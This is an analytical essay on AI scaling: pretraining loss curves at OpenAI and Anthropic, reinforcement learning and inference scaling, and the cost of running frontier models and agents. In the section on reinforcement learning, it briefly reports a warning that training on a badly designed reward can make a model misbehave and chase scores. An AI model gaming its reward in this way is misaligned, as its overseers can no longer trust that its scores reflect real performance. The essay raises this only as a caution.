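| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.732 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra has one of 2.1.

The loss fell by 0.025 in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then by 0.127 in 11 months. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. People who thought pretraining had stalled were largely right about OpenAI's main models in those years, but the stall didn't last.

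Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the 13 released models. The lines fit best with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that the speedup in METR's analysis ranged from roughly four to ten times.

The size of the speed-up depends on which models are counted. Most of the early decline came in the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 the pace was only about 0.009 a year, so starting from GPT-4 would make the speed-up look much larger. Counting only record-setting models makes it look smaller. GPT-4.5 had already reached 0.876 in February 2025, and OpenAI didn't release a better predictor until GPT-5.3-Codex a year later. The record fell by about 0.019 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2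 Astra, which is three and a half times as fast.

In 2025 OpenAI kept releasing models that predicted text worse than GPT-4.5, which it had already built. Some of the apparent stall therefore came from its decision to sell models that were cheaper to run.

GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.037 from GPT-4, about half of GPT-4's own improvement of 0.073. Diminishing returns explain some of the difference. If each step had used ten times as much computation as the one before, the scaling law would have predicted a second drop about two-thirds the size of the first. The actual drop was a bit smaller than that, but it is hard to call this a failure of the law without knowing how much computation OpenAI used for either step.

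### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own losses. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their heights. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, according to 机器之心. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.279 in June 2024, and the next two versions of Sonnet stayed there until February 2025. Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, has a loss of 0.237.

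Anthropic's long pause in 2024 and early 2025 resembles OpenAI's. 机器之心 describes the later fall in loss as a sharp steepening, but that depends on where the comparison starts. The loss fell by about 0.027 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at about the same rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. By that comparison, Anthropic resumed its earlier pace after the pause.

The unreleased models are better evidence of a speed-up. Anthropic had one at 0.238 in August 2026, one at 0.231 in September and one at 0.225 in November, a fall of 0.052 a year, which is about twice the earlier rate. That estimate rests on only three models over three months. Still, Anthropic's data rule out an industry-wide end to improvements from pretraining, and they don't support a sevenfold acceleration outside OpenAI.

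### Whether the break is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of the company's measurement method. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data.

Since GPT-5.2, six models in a row have each had a loss at least 0.017 lower than the one before. Noise is unlikely to be the cause, because random error would push some losses up and others down. The small test makes each value less certain, but every model was predicting the same text.

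Another possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a vocabulary about twice as large, and it may not have corrected the chart for the change. A larger vocabulary tends to produce longer tokens, each harder to predict, so GPT-4o and its successors could look worse than they are compared with GPT-4. This might hide some of the progress in 2024 and some of GPT-4.5's improvement. It can't explain a steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

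The choice of text worries me less than it might worry a statistician, but more than either of those problems.

The test text is all program code. If OpenAI put more code into its training mix in 2026, the loss on this test would fall even if the models had become no better at predicting other writing. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the things that pretraining teams adjust. OpenAI's own models may also have written much of its recent code, and later models trained on similar output would predict that code more accurately. Either effect could exaggerate the break, but neither is likely to account for all of it, since the same models also set records on Epoch AI's index.

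### Why the loss began to fall faster

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Meanwhile its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. Once it fixed whatever was breaking the large runs, it could apply two years of research at once and then use the spare computing power for a series of larger models. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so a few overlapping runs would fit.

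The published losses fit this account quite well. If OpenAI had kept its pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, it would have reached GPT-6.2 Astra's loss in about April 2025. By that crude standard, the company was still 19 months behind in November 2026. One step is a poor basis for a trend, and diminishing returns should have slowed the pace. But a steep fall in loss after a long stall needn't mean that pretraining has become easier than it was in 2022.

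If gw is right, the decline will slow as the backlog eventually runs out. It hadn't clearly slowed by November. The largest drop of 2026 came between GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and the unreleased model is lower still.

More computation probably explains part of that step. The newsletter Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's first model from Stargate, the company's programme of giant data centres. It also calls the model "lightly looped", meaning that text passes through some layers more than once, so the design changed along with the hardware. OpenAI credits years of research and "big bets" in pretraining, among other things. In a footnote reported by 日本時事新聞, Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing, and only part to automation.

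Help from AI is the explanation with the largest consequences, because better models could help build still better ones. But it fits the timing badly. 日本時事新聞 describes an OpenAI report of 18 November in which the pretraining staff listed the ideas that had mattered most. For GPT-6 Astra, people had come up with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, and some said it had supplied an important insight. But OpenAI had already made more than four-fifths of the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra by the time of GPT-6 Astra.

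AI could still have sped up the earlier work by writing code and running experiments, even if it contributed no important ideas. Mowshowitz reports that METR credits AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic's losses fell far less abruptly than OpenAI's. So far, the backlog and the extra computation together explain OpenAI's break better than AI does. AI's contribution is more likely to show in the next few models, if the loss keeps falling after the backlog is gone.

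### The missing computation figures

This evidence doesn't show how much a unit of computation now improves a model, because OpenAI published no training computation for any of the models. Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. If OpenAI used 100 times as much computation for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-5.2, pretraining may be yielding less per FLOP than before, but if it used three times as much, pretraining is yielding far more.

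The scaling law could in principle fill the gap by converting a drop in loss into the extra computation needed to produce it with unchanged methods. This requires knowing the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the floor and that a small improvement close to it would be a large advance. The next table shows how much the converted figure depends on the floor. It uses the exponent from Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit, about 0.18, which comes from ordinary text and may be wrong for code.

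| Assumed floor | Equivalent growth in computation, GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 (33 months) | Equivalent growth in computation, GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra (11 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 3.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 9 times |
| 0.6 | 1.6 times | 26 times |
| 0.65 | 1.7 times | 72 times |

In every row, the later 11 months brought a bigger advance than the earlier 33, so the floor's value affects the size of the acceleration but not whether there was one. The figures also combine increases in computation with improvements in data and methods. With a floor of 0.5, for instance, a ninefold increase in computation would explain the whole improvement. If computation only tripled, better data and methods would account for the other factor of three.

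Anthropic has disclosed slightly more. If most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, it lowered its loss without enormous training runs. 机器之心 reports Kaplan as saying that better algorithms account for most recent gains, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Anthropic has an interest in this point because it wants regulators to lower the computation threshold at which their rules apply. The 10²⁶ figure is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's runs grew from one model to the next. It excludes experiments and generating synthetic data, for which Kaplan says computation is still perhaps the most important resource.

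### From loss to benchmark scores

A lower loss is worth its cost only if it makes a model more useful. As evidence that it does, Pachocki mostly lists what OpenAI's models could do at each level of loss. At about 0.91, with GPT-4, models began to benefit from reasoning before they answered. When OpenAI switched its internal mathematics evaluation to a model at about 0.76, it began getting solutions to long-standing open problems one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Reinforcement learning was also improving over the same years, so some of the new abilities may have come from that rather than from lower loss.

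*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model of a common type predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. The paper also shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on nine of them and 0.01 on the tenth, so it gets nine right, with an average loss of 0.56. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 every time, so it gets all ten right, but its average loss is 0.60. The first model has the lower loss because loss depends on how much probability a model gives the right answer, but it would score lower on most benchmarks, which count only correct answers.

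Among Anthropic's 2026 models, those with lower loss mostly scored higher. 机器之心 reports the scores below, which are on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 (latest release) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
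| Unreleased (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss and score are only loosely related from one model to the next. Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher than Fable 5 with hardly any change in loss. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score, perhaps because Opus 5.5 came a month later and had better post-training. Time confounds the whole table, since pretraining and post-training both improved between June and November.

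Over longer periods, the gain in capability that accompanies a given drop in loss has changed a great deal. From o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.016 and its ECI score rose by 12 points in a year. From GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.127, eight times as much, and the score rose by about 19 points in 11 months. Reinforcement learning explains part of the difference, since it can make models with the same loss differ widely in ability. Epoch AI dates the earlier acceleration in capability to 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing.

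Researchers at METR have proposed a reason why the 2026 break is so much clearer in the loss than in the ECI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Before 2026, models may have been quickly getting better at using long reasoning, which would have raised their ECI scores without lowering their loss. If those gains slowed just as pretraining sped up, ECI scores could have kept rising at a steady rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says its note has had less review than its usual reports.

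Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 will be a better test because he named it in advance. At the rate in Cotra and Denain's fit, OpenAI would get from its unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in two or three months and to 0.68 in about four. It may choose to take longer, and if the curves flatten in 2027, caution could be the reason. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

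## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning return

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet its models became far more capable in those 33 months. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and from letting models write at length before they answer. Each makes the other more useful, so it is hard to tell how much either would improve a model by itself.

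### How a model learns from checked attempts

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up in enough detail to show where the computation goes. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems. In each round it received 48 problems and wrote 16 attempts at each, 768 in all. An attempt could contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. If the reasoning ran too long, the software cut it off and made the model answer. A program then checked the answers.

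The algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same problem. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong attempt is 0.25 below it. Training makes every token in the right attempts a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely, in proportion to those differences. A cap on the size of each change keeps a single batch from distorting the model. The updated model then writes the next round of attempts.

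If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, even though the attempts take as much compute as any others. A developer therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves, which makes training environments a growing expense. The checks also have to be sound, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments. Kaplan warned, according to 机器之心, that heavy training on even one badly designed reward can make a model misbehave and chase scores.

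Models learn slowly from reinforcement learning. A round of full-length attempts produces 11 million tokens but only 768 scores, whereas pretraining gives a correction for every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does.

By the earlier rules of thumb, writing a token takes 2N FLOP and learning from it takes another 6N, which is only a third more arithmetic per token than pretraining. Writing takes up a larger share of the chips' time than of the arithmetic, because the model produces one token at a time but can process a whole finished text at once in training. Khatri and colleagues had some chips write attempts while others updated the model. When they let the writing chips run without pausing and sent them new parameters mid-attempt, less hardware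 sat idle and the model reached about the same final accuracy with less computation.

### Spending computation on the answer

The most familiar way to use more computation on a question is to let the model reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, checks some of them and tries another approach when one fails. Reinforcement learning scores only the result, so any habit that leads to more right answers becomes more common, without anyone having to demonstrate it.

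A developer can also run the model many times and choose the best answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this formula to an invented test with four kinds of problem in equal numbers.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
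| 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Whole test | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% |

After the first step, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about 25 percentage points, because it makes another group of harder problems solvable. The gains have to shrink near 100%, so the full curve is S-shaped. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes the same pattern on real tests of mathematics and programming, where for most of the progress, cost rose roughly exponentially with each extra percentage point. It also says that the gains from o1's longer reasoning are hard to tell apart from those of brute-force repeated attempts.

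Repeated attempts require a way to pick out the right answer. A program can do this for code or a formal proof. Without one, a developer can take the most common answer, but that fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If 40% of attempts tend to give the same wrong answer and 30% the right one, more attempts only make the wrong answer more likely to be the most common. Longer reasoning produces a single answer, so it doesn't need this selection step.

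Parallel agents are copies of a model that work on different parts of a task, often under a lead agent that divides the work and combines the results. This can save a lot of time, but only on the parts that can be done separately. If four-fifths of a job can be split up, ten agents could finish it in 28% of the original time, while even a thousand would need just over 20%. Unlike independent attempts, parallel agents can also share discoveries. Ord has written about two large and very capable swarms of OpenAI agents, one of which had 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately. Ord treats how a swarm's abilities grow with its size as an open question.

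A model may use more tokens because its tasks are larger, not because it needs more computation for the same result. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a large software project needs more output than a small one, however clever the model is. If a model's time horizon and its tokens per task both double, the price of having it do an hour's worth of human work stays the same. Returns are diminishing only if the computation per task grows faster than the length of the tasks.

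### Nearly equal loss, very different capability

Some of OpenAI's models have almost the same pretraining loss, so comparing them helps separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of what comes later. In his post of 4 December 2026, Kaplan used these models to argue that limits on AI development should not rest on loss alone. His scores use AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as both 机器之心 and Faisal report. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

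| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The internal index is close to the public one for these older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both, and o1 scores 143 on the public index. The two indexes differ more for recent models, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 179.4 on AECI but 174 on the public index. Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in the publicly available set-up, so comparisons between the two companies are less reliable than comparisons within one.

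o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o and came out 11 months later. On the public scale, 20 points is the whole distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI relied mainly on a larger pretrained model, gained only 10 points over GPT-4o despite its much lower loss. By this measure, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were worth about twice as much as the extra pretraining. They were probably much cheaper to develop too, although OpenAI has published neither bill.

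The table doesn't show how much of the 22 points came from training and how much from letting o3 write more. The models also differed in more than their reasoning. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, gained almost three points over its predecessor, so ordinary improvements in post-training also raise scores.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes it easier to separate the gains from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning, because users could set how long it reasoned. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord used Epoch AI's data to compare it with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the model Anthropic probably built it from. With the same number of tokens, the newer model did only slightly better on a mathematics test. It gained more when it wrote about 30 times as much. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the training cost of the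 first reasoning models, while getting their full performance cost around 30 times as much per answer.

But the older model could not have achieved the same result just by writing 30 times as much, because it had not learned to make good use of such long reasoning. The extra tokens account for most of the improvement at the time of use, but reinforcement learning taught the newer model to use them well.

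### Ord's comparison

Ord then asked what happens as developers keep adding reinforcement learning. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. They plot accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, against the computation used in reinforcement learning and the computation used per answer. Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in computation.

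With 100 times as much computation per answer, o1's accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in computation per answer therefore added about 30 percentage points, while each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about 16. Ord treats the second gain as exactly half the first, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much computation.

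Small errors in reading the charts can change the result substantially. If the rise were from 33% to 66%, each tenfold increase in computation would add 16.5 points. The requirement would then be 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much computation instead of 10,000. If a better training method doubled Ord's slope, the requirement would fall from 10,000 times to 100.

Ord checked the estimate against a chart from o3's launch that extends the training curve by another factor of ten. Across the two models, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a version of AIME from about 26% to 88%, close to the predicted rate. Ord also found that o3, with roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on tests of software engineering and science, but this is weaker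 evidence because Ord had to assume that GPT-5 had received another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance roughly as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. Ord then compares both with pretraining. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times as much computation at use could match a hundredfold increase in training, and by Ord's ratio, the same gain would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundredfold increase in pretraining, so producing another through reinforcement learning would take an impractical amount of computation. The millionfold estimate deserves much less confidence than the 10,000, because it combines two uncertain conversions and part of the earlier research concerned board games.

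Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that for problems a model can already solve with more reasoning, extra computation at use is often more cost-effective. It objects that Ord read his slopes from a few data points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. However, Ord reproduces a later version of the o1 charts in which OpenAI labelled the axes with relative amounts of computation, and those labels confirm the hundredfold range. This answers only part of the objection, because the slopes still come from few data points.

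Epoch AI's other objection is more damaging. The slopes come from o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained when reinforcement learning was still a small part of the budget and the company had little reason to make it efficient. Developers have since found better algorithms and more varied tasks. They have also put much of their effort into new kinds of work, where progress would not show up on a mathematics test.

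The exchange rate is also limited to tasks on which both methods can reach the same accuracy. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not have done before, no matter how much computation they used to answer. For those tasks, the exchange rate undervalues the training.

### Measured curves

Khatri and colleagues give a more controlled picture, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip) and measured accuracy every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. They found that this S-shaped curve fitted the results more reliably than a power law:

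R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the model's success rate after C units of computation, and R₀ is its success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which R approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply R rises.

Suppose a model's success rate starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. At C_mid, the model succeeds 40% of the time. Ten times as much computation raises this to 56%, and another factor of ten raises it to just under 60%. If B were 0.5, the same two steps would raise the rate from 40% to 50% and then to 56%. A low B therefore slows progress but spreads it over a much larger range of computation.

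The formula makes Epoch AI's objection more precise. Near the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by roughly 0.58 × B × (A − R₀), so doubling B doubles the gain. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues' method, has more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used algorithm. If that difference carries over to frontier models, it would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to about 100, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it does.

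Some technical choices changed the ceiling, while others, such as changing the order of the problems or penalising long answers, mostly affected how quickly the model approached it. The largest single gain came from more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Because of rounding, the chips that generated the attempts and the chips that updated the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and the added precision reduced this mismatch.

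They also found that a method can look better in a short run but have a lower ceiling. This makes research expensive, because a small experiment may favour the wrong method. Fitting the curve reduces this problem. When they fitted it to the first half of their largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, it closely predicted the second half.

Extrapolating further would be riskier. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' computing budgets. Until then, a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits about as well as the S-curve. Predictions from either were highly reliable up to twice the computation in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. They would be little help to a developer deciding whether to use ten times as much.

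The ceiling also applies to only one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues increased computation by training repeatedly on the same problems, while a frontier developer can add new tasks or start from a stronger base model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, ranks model size as the most effective of the ways Khatri and colleagues found to scale up. A larger model, with 16 expert sub-networks, matched the final performance of the 8-billion-parameter model after a sixth as much reinforcement learning, and then surpassed it. Better pretraining can therefore reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed, an effect left out of cost comparisons that treat the two stages as alternatives.

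### A one-time boost?

Reinforcement learning looked so productive in 2024 and 2025 partly because developers had used so little of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. At that share, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training computation by only about a third. The table works through Ord's reasoning in several steps, holding pretraining constant.

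| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Growth in total training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 5.5 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | 9.2 times |

By Ord's estimate, each row gives the same improvement as tripling the tokens per answer. The first requires a developer to use 9% more computation, and the third 450% more. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested the company had already reached the third row. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and expected "another jump or two" before the gains that take relatively little computation ran out.

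The arithmetic is sound, and reinforcement learning could grow faster than total computation only temporarily. But it can keep improving models after it uses as much computation as pretraining, because it can then grow as fast as the total. If a company's total computation triples each year, Ord's rate implies an annual gain equivalent to using about 1.7 times as many tokens per answer, before any improvement in methods. All else being equal, capability would grow more slowly than it did while reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining.

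The jump in AECI score from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, at nearly equal loss, suggests that post-training was still producing large gains in 2026. Some of the improvement may have come from cleaner data or longer reasoning. But a jump of that size in two months would be surprising if reinforcement learning could barely improve models any further.

Past capability scores only loosely fit the idea of a one-time boost. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* says that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and the growing focus on reinforcement learning. The single speed-up per company that nostalgebraist describes would also fit a one-time boost. But *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of faster growth in time horizons to February or March 2024. OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, its first reasoning model, until that September, and several models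 without long reasoning were already on the faster trend. Estimates of when the trend changed can easily be off by months because they rely on so few record-setting models, and Epoch AI's estimate for time horizons is October 2024. Still, something other than reasoning models may have started the acceleration.

Capability growth also didn't slow in the 16 months after Grok 4. This doesn't refute Ord's prediction about reinforcement learning, because improvements in pretraining could have hidden any decline in returns from it in 2026. Ord had described pretraining as stalled and worried that developers were losing their ability to turn more computation into more intelligence, but three months later OpenAI's pretraining loss began its steep fall.

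### Why the indexes show no break in 2026

METR proposed a similar hypothesis about output tokens in a note of 5 December 2026. OpenAI's loss has a break in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own Capability Index (MCI) has a matching one. The three researchers who wrote the note, who also worked on the capability update by Kinniment and colleagues, would have expected one because a model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

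Techkoll reports that both indexes let models vary how much they write, so a score can rise through better prediction or through better use of output tokens. An invented example shows how this could hide a break. Suppose better use of tokens added 13 points in 2025 and better prediction added 2, and that each added 8 in 2026. The index would rise by 15 points and then by 16, even though the contribution from pretraining had quadrupled from 2 points to 8.

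The models with nearly equal loss are good evidence for the second skill, since something other than pretraining raised o3 so far above GPT-4o. There is also evidence that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found this in its own models. Epoch AI says that models' ability to reason within a single step, before writing anything, appears to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause.

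No one has tested whether OpenAI's progress in using tokens slowed just as its pretraining improved. One test would give every OpenAI model since 2024 the same small token limit. If METR is right, scores under that limit should rise much faster from early 2026, and the extra benefit from unlimited reasoning should grow more slowly than it did in 2025. Without such results, it is also possible that the break in the loss looks larger than it is because OpenAI's test text is all code.

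Anthropic's record is almost the reverse of OpenAI's, with a clear break in capability scores and a less clear one in loss. METR attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's loss having been fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. Two skills that improve at different times could produce both patterns, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic expanded its reinforcement learning later, which would fit the timing of its results. But a theory that lets the timing of each skill vary can fit many histories, and neither company has published how much reinforcement learning it used, which would show whether the theory fits this one.

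## What it costs to run frontier models

Customers pay for every token a model writes, so the long reasoning that made models more capable in 2024 and 2025 also made them more expensive to use. By one estimate, the price of running the best available model on hard tests has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. But the price of matching an earlier model's score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Both can happen at once because the best available model keeps changing, while the earlier score stays fixed.

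### The rising price of record scores

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured both trends with the same data in *The Price of Progress* (2026). They calculated the price of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the token prices of each model's cheapest provider by the number of tokens the model used when Epoch AI tested it. The prices came from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website and covered April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science; a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix.

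The price of running the record-holding models rose roughly exponentially, by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The range is wide partly because records are rare, so the frontier samples contain only five to seven models per benchmark. In one extreme case in late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

Setting a new record score can cost more than setting the last one even when tokens get cheaper. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, computation becomes ten times cheaper, but improving the score by 1% takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much.

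Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond came from paying more. Among models with the best score for their price, a year of progress raised a score of 50% to about 79%, but only to about 66% if the price stayed the same. Holding the price fixed made much less difference in mathematics and software. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on those tests, since it doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

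Prices at the frontier rose again in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task at its highest effort setting, about 60% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for it, but the new model used fewer tokens. On coding tasks it used only a third as many, and the cost per task rose by just 15%. (The firm changed its tests in October, which probably explains why its results page now gives a top figure of $6.24 for the same model.)

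In November, however, OpenAI's best model probably became cheaper to run, even as it improved. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, at a 20% lower price per token. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model also needs fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

### The cost of an hour of agent work

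People also charge more for longer tasks, so a rising cost per task doesn't by itself make agents worse value. In December 2025, Ord proposed a fairer measure in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which is the cost of a task at the limit of a model's 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. The horizon is measured in hours of human work, so the result can be compared with an hourly wage.

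Ord used a METR chart that plots time horizon against spending per task. METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable because METR keeps a model running until its performance stops improving, and often well past that point. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so every constant hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. The point where the cheapest such line touches a model's curve is what Ord calls its sweet spot, after which extra spending brings diminishing returns. Ord also marks a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

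At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, the models cost from $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 an hour, for o3. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. The models cost far more near the limits of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost per task rose from about $10 to $240 while the task length less than tripled. On tasks of an hour and a half, which o3 had only an even chance of completing, it cost $350 an hour, or about $525 per task.

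Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend. But Ord notes that the prices for OpenAI's models, which are the ones that made agents look as expensive as people, seem to have been estimates based on o1, and the true costs could be several times lower.

The method is also biased towards high costs, because the chart shows the spending limit per task, not the average. Suppose an agent solves typical two-hour tasks for $5 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $40 each. METR fits the time horizon to tasks of every length, so those few long successes may raise it to two hours, but they count only if the limit is at least $40. Dividing that $40 limit by the two-hour horizon gives $20 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost $2.50 an hour.

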